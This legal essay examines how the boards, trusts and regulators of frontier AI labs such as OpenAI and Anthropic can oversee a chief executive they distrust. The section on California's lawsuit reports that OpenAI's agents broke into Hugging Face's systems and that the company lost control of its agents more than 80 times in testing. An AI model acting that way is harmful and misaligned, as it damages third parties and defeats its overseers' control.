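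Plaintiffs did better in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that management must report problems. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board's minutes didn't show that they had told the directors. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers reported to the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Because Blue Bell made one kind of product, its directors needed their own system for learning whether that product was safe.

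The 2021 *Boeing* decision is the closest of these cases to a frontier lab's situation, because it involved a complex product, a technical workforce and a board that depended on management to explain both. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not discuss it regularly, and that staff had no channel for taking safety complaints to the board. Management sometimes raised safety with the board, but only when and how it chose.

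The stockholders also accused Boeing's directors of ignoring the first crash as a warning sign. They alleged that the board treated it mainly as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the claims against the directors to continue on both grounds. Insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

*Marchand* and *Boeing* show what a complaint needs to contain, but neither court decided whether the allegations were true. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes they are and asks whether they would amount to a breach. Most oversight claims fail even that test, because directors can usually point to a committee, some minutes and a few presentations, and evidence that they knew they were neglecting their duty is rare.

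### How the oversight cases apply to an AI lab

A stockholder would struggle to show that OpenAI or Anthropic has no safety reporting system. OpenAI has the SSC, and Anthropic has a board committee on safety and risk. Each company also has a written framework and staff who apply it. The complaints in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases described less oversight than this.

The danger for a distrustful board is ignoring warning signs. If directors learn that the chief executive misreported a safety approval, as Toner says OpenAI's directors did before 2023, they have a reason to doubt the reporting system. If they then carry on as before, they look more like Boeing's board after the first crash. They don't have to dismiss anyone, because the duty requires only that they respond in good faith. They could instead ask for the original records or order a second review, and a court would be very unlikely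 to hold them liable for choosing a milder step.

Directors' duty of oversight may not cover a broken safety commitment. The oversight cases mostly concern companies that broke the law, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to extend the duty to ordinary business risk. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market. A lab could argue that its safety framework is a voluntary policy, and that misjudging a model's risks is a business misjudgment, like misjudging the risks of a loan.

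That argument is weaker now. Under California's SB-53, a lab that breaks its own framework can also be breaking the law, though it is still unclear when. Blue Bell's case also weakens the argument, because a lab that exists to develop AI safely can hardly call safety a side issue.

### What officers owe the board

Boards depend on others to tell them about problems. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Stockholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had taken part in it. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own area, and must deal with warning signs or report them upward.

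An officer's duty usually covers only the work that officer runs. A lab's head of safety would have to report a skipped test, but the finance chief normally wouldn't have to look for one. The chief executive has the widest duty because that job covers the whole company. Laster added that officers might have to report a warning sign outside their own department if it is serious enough.

The other officers owe their duties to the corporation, not to the chief executive who hired them, which helps a board that has lost faith in the chief executive. If the chief executive tells the head of safety to leave a test out of the board's papers, obeying could breach those duties. Directors can remind senior staff of this in writing. But ordinary researchers are not officers, and an officer who speaks up may still be fired.

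The McDonald's suit also shows that a plaintiff may gain little from a legal duty. The court later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded when they learned of the harassment problem. It then dismissed the claim against Fairhurst too, because the stockholders could not sue him on the company's behalf when the board was fit to decide whether to do so. A lab's board can decide to sue an officer without waiting for stockholders, and it can impose other sanctions, such as cutting the officer's pay.

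### Relying on an officer the directors doubt

Delaware law doesn't require directors to check everything personally. Section 141(e) of the corporation statute fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on outside experts if the director reasonably believes they are competent in the subject and the company chose them with reasonable care.

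Without this protection, few sensible people would join a board. A banker on an AI lab's board can read the safety team's report and vote on a model without becoming liable just because the report turns out to be wrong. But a chief executive can also use the protection to discourage questions, by telling directors they are legally safe if they accept what the staff have prepared.

The protection depends on good faith. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale after a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to protect them. It held that the statute covers "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that the directors should have asked how he had arrived at the price. They had no particular reason to think him dishonest, so a director who does have such a reason is in a weaker position than they were.

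How much weaker depends on what the director knows. A vague feeling that the chief executive is too smooth probably changes nothing. A director who knows that the chief executive made one false statement about a safety approval should be wary of the next statement about safety approvals, though the falsehood has less bearing on a revenue figure that the auditors have checked. A director who has concluded that the board can't believe the chief executive, as Toner said the four had in 2023, probably can't rely in good faith on the chief executive's word alone.

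The statute protects each director separately, so directors on the same board can have different protection. In 2023, Sutskever sent his memo about Altman to three of the other directors but not to Brockman. If the board had then voted on a new model, the three who read the memo would have had less protection than a director who had not seen it. This difference might lead directors to avoid reading such warnings or writing down their doubts. But deliberately avoiding bad news is itself a form of bad faith, and directors can be held liable for it under the oversight cases if a plaintiff can prove it.

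A director who doubts the chief executive is better off relying on other sources. Section 141(e) protects reliance on the head of safety, the test records, a board committee or an outside laboratory just as fully as reliance on the chief executive. If the directors ask the head of safety to confirm the chief executive's account, and have no reason to doubt the answer, they regain most of their legal protection and gain a second source of information. This works less well if the second source only repeats what the chief executive wanted it to say, so the directors should ask where the information came from.

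Directors rarely pay damages for relying on the wrong person. Delaware law lets a company's charter free directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most Delaware companies have such a clause. It would usually protect a director who naively believed a chief executive, even without section 141(e). Directors who knew not to trust the chief executive face the greatest legal risk and are also the most able to act.

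### What stockholders can enforce

Under Section 367, a stockholder must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares to sue a PBC's directors for balancing the interests badly. For a company on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Several stockholders can combine their holdings to reach the threshold.

Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, so a pension fund or a wealthy individual could easily hold $2 million of them. OpenAI's shares do not trade there, and a 2% stake is worth far more. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* put the company's value at $852 billion in May 2026, which makes 2% worth about $17 billion. Only a few very large investors could bring such a claim against OpenAI, and they would probably worry more about delays than about hasty releases.

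The OpenAI Foundation is an exception because its stake is far above the threshold and it exists to serve the mission. But it can replace the company's directors, which is quicker than suing them. If the Foundation's board is unwilling to replace them, it is unlikely to sue, particularly since most of its members are also directors of the company.

The threshold applies to claims about balancing, but a small stockholder can still bring an ordinary derivative suit accusing directors of ignoring warning signs. Anthropic's listing therefore exposes its board to many more potential plaintiffs for both kinds of suit. However, stockholders usually sue after the share price has fallen, and a model can be dangerous for a long time before investors lose money on it.

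### Musk's lawsuit as a test of what donors can enforce

People who give money to a charity generally can't sue over how it uses an outright gift. American law leaves enforcement mainly to state attorneys general. Donors have a better chance if their gifts came with conditions, and Elon Musk tried to show that his had.

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In his 2024 lawsuit, he claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by moving to a structure with a for-profit arm, and he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. Gold and Delouya report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that he asked the court to order more than $130 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations had come with no commitment that OpenAI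 would remain a nonprofit, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit entity.

Before the trial, the court refused Musk's request for an injunction to stop the restructuring. He had sought it partly because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not approved the plan, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called such an order "extraordinary and rarely granted". Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes her as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials. By the time of the trial, both attorneys general had agreed not to oppose a revised plan, so a ruling for Musk would have overturned an arrangement they had negotiated.

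The jury did not decide that question because it found, on 18 May 2026, that Musk had sued too late. It had heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for about 90 minutes. Musk had three years to sue over a charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment. He said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but the jury found that he knew of the conduct as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims.

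The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) notes that the verdict form covered only the time limits. The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether a donor could have a chief executive removed. The jury also made no finding about Musk's motives, although OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

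Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Some later headlines about an appeal refer to a different case, the trade-secrets suit that his company xAI brought against OpenAI. xAI appealed the dismissal of that suit in July 2026 (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

The case is weak evidence about donors in general, because a donor who sued sooner might get a ruling on the main question. But it shows how impractical this form of enforcement is. Musk missed the deadline even though he could pay for years of litigation and had once sat on OpenAI's board. An ordinary donor would know far less about what happens inside the lab.

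### The attorneys general

State attorneys general are in a much stronger position to enforce the mission. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, as the Delaware Department of Justice has pointed out, so she does not have to prove that she is a donor or shareholder. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. These powers cover the OpenAI Foundation but not Anthropic, which has no nonprofit parent.

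The memorandum gives California regular access to OpenAI. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. A director on that committee who doubts the chief executive can use the meetings to say so to officials with legal power.

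The Foundation must also give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or materially weakens its special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Bonta's office can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense and demand the information it needs. These powers would help stop a chief executive from quietly dismantling the Foundation's control. They do not apply to model releases, and 21 days is a short time to study a complicated transaction.

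If OpenAI and California disagree about the memorandum, the San Francisco Superior Court decides. It has no end date, and neither party can terminate the memorandum alone. The memorandum lists no penalties, so California would have to persuade a judge to order a suitable remedy. Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, and he expressly relied on what the company told him. He has more power than a director, but he too started out depending on management's account.

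### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta's office opened a formal investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and it served a subpoena at the end of September. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware had served one too. On 16 November, California sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, though not over the directors' fiduciary duties.

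California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI broke unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. The complaint names no individual director but leaves room for defendants the state may identify later.

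In its claim about misleading statements, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it had strong safeguards while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a court accepts that theory, a lab that publishes a safety rule and breaks it may have deceived its customers, whatever its legal form. California could then use the same law against Anthropic, even though the state has no charity to supervise there.

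California is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. An order to change OpenAI's practices would matter far more, because a judge could require safeguards that the board had failed to get from management.

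OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

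The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told investigators. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Companies often resist subpoenas for ordinary legal reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, and a judge may find that OpenAI was entitled to do so. But if California is right, even a state with subpoena power has struggled to find out what happened inside the lab, whereas the Foundation's directors can ask for the same records without a subpoena.

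## Who appoints the directors and how independent they are

The OpenAI Foundation's directors can ask for records that California has struggled to get, but at least one director must be willing to do so. Directors are more willing to press a chief executive who didn't choose them and can't have them replaced. OpenAI and Anthropic both prevent ordinary stockholders from choosing most directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints the entire commercial board, while at Anthropic, a trust and the founders divide the appointments.

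Companies usually call a director independent if the person doesn't work for them and has no tie, such as a large contract, that could affect their judgement. In 2023 OpenAI considered only financial interests, and counted its own chief executive, Sam Altman, as independent. A financial test also can't detect friendship or loyalty. McCauley, for example, doubted Bret Taylor's impartiality because Taylor had known Altman for a long time.

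### OpenAI's two boards

The Foundation's board can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group PBC because the Foundation holds a special class of shares, called Class N. Microsoft and the other investors can't appoint any directors. If the company's directors ignored warnings about Altman, the Foundation could replace all of them without going to court or getting investors' approval.

The Foundation has no stockholders, so its directors choose their own colleagues and successors. As one of those directors, Altman has a vote on who will supervise him. The 2023 deadlock over new directors suggests how much such a vote can matter.

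The power to replace a board is most useful when the people who hold it do not sit on that board. At OpenAI, most members of the Foundation's board are also directors of the company. If the company's directors accepted a safety report that they should have questioned, the Foundation's board could remove them, but most of its members would be voting on their own removal.

One advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards hear what management tells the company. A wholly separate nonprofit board would need someone, probably management, to pass this on. The overlap also lets the directors act quickly, because once a majority of them have lost faith in the chief executive, they don't have to persuade a second set of directors who have read different papers.

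Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement with the attorneys general protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out charitable grants, with little control over the business. But because so many directors serve on both boards, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She did not accuse any director of giving in to that temptation. She also said outsiders find it hard to judge how well such a company is governed, because it doesn't have to publish much.

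Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two Foundation directors with no vote on the company's board, can object to that board's decisions without having taken part in them. But they are a small minority on the Foundation's board, so to replace a company director they would have to persuade several colleagues who serve on the company's board with that director.

Christiano has also served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT); TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* named him as a member in 2023. There are evidently few people who understand the technology and don't work for a lab.

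A director's outside business can create a real conflict of interest and also give a chief executive an excuse to remove a critic, as D'Angelo's case showed. His company's purchases were a good reason to watch how he voted on prices or access to models, but a weaker reason to remove him from the board. The outside directors can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which ties disqualify someone and applying the rule themselves.

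OpenAI's arrangement may also change if the company goes public. One person quoted by Fortune (2026) said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI had trouble getting a good valuation because of its structure and asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. This is speculation, but any change to the Foundation's right to appoint directors would weaken the one power that doesn't depend on management's cooperation. The Foundation's board would have to consent to such a change.

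### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic separated voting power from financial ownership more thoroughly. In its October 2026 prospectus, it described five classes of common stock. Its founders vote through a limited liability company called Founder LLC.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
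| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Class N shares at Anthropic are almost the opposite of Class N shares at OpenAI. Google and Amazon hold Anthropic's, according to thezvi, and the shares give them no ordinary vote. The shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%.

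Large investors can still influence the board without votes. Rijo also found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Even if Google makes no threats, a director voting to hold back a model may therefore have to consider whether the delay will cost the company money it has planned for.

The trust has gained its seats gradually. Anthropic created Class T when it closed its Series C round, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the number of seats would rise as the company reached certain dates and funding totals. The trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors in late 2023, when OpenAI dismissed Altman, and now elects four of seven.

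Founder LLC is much newer. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of Anthropic's filing and finds that Anthropic added the founder share after the earliest one. Before the listing, holders of ordinary common stock elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred stock, mostly investors, elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. With their 50.1%, the founders now decide all three seats.

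The 50.1% of voting rights doesn't fall if Anthropic issues more shares or the founders sell some of theirs. Anthropic warned investors about this, according to a CNBC report cited in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The company also warned that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual co-founders may differ from those of other stockholders, and that those stockholders will find it harder to vote directors out.

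### Who controls the founders' vote

Dario Amodei doesn't control Founder LLC alone. Each continuing founder has one vote in it, according to Financial Express, and a majority decides how to cast the Class F share. With all seven founders voting, a majority is four, so Dario and Daniela Amodei need two more votes from Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

This limits the chief executive's power. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts it with SpaceX, whose public offering concentrated power in Elon Musk. If four of the founders lost confidence in Amodei, they could vote to replace him as a director when his seat came up, without the trust's help. The board would still decide whether he remained chief executive.

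It is hard to say how likely the founders are to split. Anthropic told investors that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since, and some have known each other for more than a decade. People with that history may notice a change in a colleague long before an outside director does, but they may also forgive more. Each founder also has a fortune in the company's shares.

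If the founders can't agree, the Class F share votes in proportion to everyone else's votes, so the other stockholders in effect decide. The founders can't split evenly while all seven vote, but they could once one has left. Amodei's other votes might then matter a little. Rijo noted that he votes the shares of two charities as well as his own, which gives him slightly more say among Class A holders than his own stake would.

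### How Anthropic chooses trustees

The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they would not lose money if a profitable model were delayed, but nearly everyone at the company with the expertise to advise them on the delay would.

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

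Letting trustees choose their successors is risky because few outsiders can correct a bad choice. Stockholders don't elect the trustees, and no court or regulator approves them. If the first five were too close to the founders, they could choose successors who were also too close. Because terms last one year, trustees can quickly drop a colleague who isn't paying attention, but they can also drop one who asks awkward questions.

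The membership has changed a good deal. Christiano has moved to the OpenAI Foundation's board. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, has also left. In a parting statement published by Anthropic, he said the company was "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". His praise is more credible because he has no stake in the company, but people rarely use parting statements to criticise.

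Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs the trust. AI safety is one of four areas of expertise the prospectus lists for trustees, alongside national security, public policy and social enterprise. thezvi argues that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Limited safety expertise may matter less for the trustees' main job, choosing directors, because a person can judge character without being able to read a safety test. But trustees who distrusted the chief executive would have to decide whether his account of a technical dispute was misleading, and most would need help to do so.

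### Who can override the trust

Outsiders have worried from the start about who can override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) set out three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders, well above half, could also make a change without the trustees' consent, which the article described as a failsafe against the trustees.

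The override also meant that investors who disliked the trustees' decisions might be able to take away their power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made this argument and also pointed to a clause that let groups of stockholders enforce the trust agreement if they had held enough shares for long enough. Anthropic had published neither the size of the supermajority nor the other thresholds, so outsiders couldn't tell whether two or three big investors would be enough. In June 2026, Fortune still described an investor supermajority as the trust's main weakness.

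The public offering shifted the power to override the trust away from outside investors. NPR reported that all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. thezvi, who read the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. These may be separate procedures, since a company can take away some of a trust's powers without dissolving it. On either account, the founders must agree to get rid of the trust but can't do it alone.

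This arrangement is safer for a trust meant to resist commercial pressure, because Google and Amazon can't vote it out. If dissolving the trust takes all seven founders, any one of them can save it. But the override now belongs to the chief executive and his closest colleagues, which is a danger for trustees who distrust him. He would presumably vote to dissolve a trust that was trying to remove him, so the trustees would need at least one of the other six founders, who include his sister, to refuse.

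The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which thezvi explains are given out by Anthropic almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. This favours people who have given up some of their own gain and may care more than most about the mission. They still might not side with the trustees against a chief executive, just as most of OpenAI's staff declined to side with its board in 2023.

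### When the founders leave

Class F ends when most of the co-founders have left, not on a fixed date, and the employees' Class E shares end with it. The ordinary stockholders would then elect the three directors the founders now choose. The trust would still elect the other four, and thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on.

The board will also split at that point into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Companies once used such staggered boards to stop hostile takeovers, because a buyer who wins one annual election replaces only about a third of the directors. Most large American companies have dropped staggered boards this century because they make directors less answerable to stockholders.

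Longer terms help a board that doubts its chief executive because directors with three years left can ask unpopular questions without worrying about next year's vote. However, longer terms also protect directors who never ask such questions.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T share. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. This protection is limited, because the new owner could elect four directors who cared mostly about profit, and they could easily satisfy the duty to balance interests.

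### What the "controlled company" exemption allows

Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and to leave executive pay and director nominations to independent directors. It exempts controlled companies, in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors, on the theory that the controlling holder can protect its own interests.

Reuters and CNBC attribute Anthropic's exemption to the trust's power to elect most of the board. The Legal 500 attributes it to the founders' share, which Anthropic issued just before the offering so that the exemption would apply from the first day of trading. If Reuters and CNBC are right, the exemption could outlast the founders.

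Anthropic uses the exemption only for its nominating and corporate governance committee, where Daniela Amodei has a seat. A majority of its board is independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees. A nominating and governance committee typically looks for new directors, evaluates current ones and proposes rules for how the board works.

There is some justification for her seat on the committee, since she knows the company well and the founders can decide three of the board seats whatever the committee recommends. But it becomes a drawback when the directors begin to doubt her brother, the chief executive. They may want to discuss adding a director with technical knowledge, changing who sets the agenda or meeting more often without management. At most listed companies, they could raise those ideas first in a committee with no executives on it, whereas at Anthropic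 she would take part in that discussion.

### How trustees who distrusted Dario Amodei could act

Anthropic's trust can't dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)". NDTV Profit reads the 2026 prospectus the same way. The trustees can only elect and remove directors, and the directors decide who runs the company.

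The trustees would first have to find out that something was wrong. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or of most of the company's shares. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) assumes that the purpose was to give the trustees time to act through their directors. Such notices help with large transactions, but they wouldn't cover a safety report that left out a failed test. The trustees would probably depend on a director or a member of staff to tell them about that.

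The trustees would then speak to the directors they had elected, who in early October 2026 were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The trustees can explain why they are worried and ask what the directors know, but they can't give orders. Directors owe their duties to the company, and a director who votes to dismiss a chief executive only because a trustee said so hasn't made an informed decision. TheWrap predicted in 2023 that the directors would remember who had nominated them and why. That makes them likely to listen to the trustees, but it doesn't guarantee that they will vote as the trustees want.

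If the directors disagreed, the trustees could replace them. This is the trustees' strongest power, but a majority of a seven-member board is four, so the trust needs to fill all four of its seats with directors who side with it. One new director who turns out to admire Amodei would deny it that majority. thezvi adds that the terms for one of the four seats are more complicated than for the others.

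Anthropic had such a gap in 2026. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May, and loops found his seat still empty on 7 October. With three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders, the board could have split evenly. The company's certificate of incorporation at the time let the chief executive break ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

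Amodei would clearly have had a conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal. But a board that distrusted him would probably have begun with something smaller, such as hiring an outside expert to review a safety report. He could have argued that this was ordinary business, and if the other directors had agreed, he would have decided the matter himself. For about five months, the trust could elect a majority of the board but hadn't done so. Filling the vacancy would have increased the trust's power more than most changes to its founding documents.

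If the trustees get four reliable directors and the board votes four to three to restrict or remove Amodei, the founders could replace any of the three other directors who had wavered. They could also seek the votes they need to override the trust. Even without those votes, they could threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them, which no share class prevents.

The trustees would be wise to approach the other founders before the vote. Telling them would risk a leak to Amodei, but they might revolt, as happened at OpenAI in 2023, if the trustees kept the plan from them.

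TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that during OpenAI's crisis, investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. Israel's answer was reasonable in 2023, because the trust then elected only one director and the board also had duties to stockholders. Now that the trust has four board seats, Hadfield's answer is the better one, at least on whether the board could vote to dismiss the chief executive. The founders' new powers make it less likely that a dismissal would last.

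OpenAI's directors would have fewer steps to take, because a majority that sits on both boards can act against the chief executive at the company without persuading any trustees. But if that majority is too trusting, there is no separate body to replace it. At Anthropic, trustees who don't attend board meetings can at least notice that the directors have stopped asking questions.

### Independence and knowledge

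Appointment rules can keep a chief executive from choosing the directors, but he may still influence the board indirectly. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since it began, so every director joined while he was in charge. At OpenAI, nearly everyone who voted against Altman lost their seat, and later directors joined knowing this. This doesn't prove that any director at either company is timid, but people who expect to fight the chief executive may decline to join, and a board that wants to avoid conflict may not invite them.

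A director who is willing to disagree is also of limited use without knowledge of AI companies. The people who know most about AI companies often run businesses that compete with a lab or, like D'Angelo's, buy from it. loops presumes that Kreps, a technology executive, left Anthropic's board because of a conflict of interest. Strict conflict-of-interest rules exclude such people and leave more seats for executives from medicine, finance or entertainment, who have no reason to favour the lab but are less able to tell when its staff are leaving something out.

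Adding three independent directors who can't judge a safety test could make oversight worse if everyone else assumes they are checking the results.

Appointing researchers such as Kolter and Christiano can avoid this problem, since they know the technology but don't run a business that depends on it. One such director can explain to the others why a result is suspicious. But the other directors may stop trying to understand the results themselves and vote with the expert, which would leave the chief executive with only one person to persuade.

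Tougher directors can also make a board less well informed if it relies on management for information. A chief executive who expects sympathy may describe a problem early and ask for advice. If the same person expects the directors to use each admission as grounds for dismissal, it is safer to answer only what they ask. This is less of a problem if the directors can get the test records and speak to the researchers themselves, because the chief executive then gains little by staying quiet and looks worse when the directors find out.

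## How directors get information without the chief executive

Under Section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, a director of a Delaware corporation can inspect its books and records without the chief executive's permission. Each director holds this right individually, so one director with doubts can use it even if the rest of the board is satisfied.

### What a director has to show

The director needs a purpose "reasonably related to the director's position as a director". Checking a safety report before voting on a release should easily qualify, while collecting material for a competitor would not. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection, and the company must then prove that the purpose is improper. The court can decide the request in a short proceeding and set conditions, such as requiring the director to keep the documents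 confidential.

The right can extend to other directors' personal messages. John Schnatter, the founder of the pizza chain Papa John's, lost his job as chief executive but stayed on as a director. He requested records to find out whether the other directors had breached their duties by forcing him out, and Papa John's rejected most of his request. The company also argued that a related lawsuit he had filed made the request improper, according to Winston & Strawn's *New Chancery Guidance On Books And Records Law*. Chancellor Andre Bouchard disagreed and ruled for Schnatter in *John Schnatter v. Papa John's International, Inc* (2019). The other directors had to produce relevant text messages and private emails, according to *Chancery Clarifies Directors Right to Corporate Records* (2019).

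Schnatter made his demand in July 2018 and won in January 2019, according to the National Law Review. A frontier lab can release several models in that time. The right is therefore more useful before a lawsuit, because company lawyers who expect to lose have little reason to refuse a director's demand.

Chief executives can use the right too if they are directors, as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are. Directors who write memos like the one Sutskever sent in 2023 should assume that the chief executive may read those memos, along with any messages about him on their personal phones.

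A director also has to know what to ask for. In *Chammas v. NavLink*, a 2016 case, the Court of Chancery distinguished records that a director may inspect from everyday business messages. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* concludes that directors should request what they need, not "all communications". At a lab, a director could ask for the logs of every dangerous-capability test on the version due for release, and the record of who approved it. Directors can't request the logs of a specific test if they don't know it took place, so it makes sense to ask first for a list of every test that staff started, including those they abandoned.

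Section 220(d) gives directors access to records, but it doesn't oblige a researcher to explain to a director why a score fell between two drafts of a report. A director probably couldn't use it to run new tests on a model either.

### What Delaware changed in 2025

Delaware rewrote Section 220 in March 2025, mainly to restrict stockholders' access to company records. Stockholders can now usually get only the formal documents the statute lists, such as board minutes and the papers directors received when they made a decision. A stockholder who wants anything more, such as emails, must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary.

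Directors kept their broader right to inspect records. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Overview of the DGCL's Newly-Enacted Safe Harbor Procedures and Books and Records* (2025) explains that the new wording clarifies that the list does not limit directors. The official summary of the Delaware General Assembly's *SB 21* (2025), which made the changes, describes the inspection amendments only as they apply to stockholders.

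The amendments still matter to mission-driven labs, because the bodies that appoint their directors are stockholders. If Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) wanted staff messages about a failed test, it would face the new restrictions, but a director it had elected would not. The OpenAI Foundation, as a stockholder of OpenAI Group PBC, faces the same restrictions, though it has other rights by contract. Board minutes and papers would not help either body much, since they mostly record what management chose to tell the directors.

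### California's "absolute" right

Directors of California nonprofits have a stronger right under section 6334 of the state's Corporations Code, which lets them inspect and copy documents of every kind at any reasonable time. Under the full wording, reproduced in Nonprofit Law Blog's *California*, the right is "absolute" and also covers the organisation's physical property, which could include a lab's server rooms.

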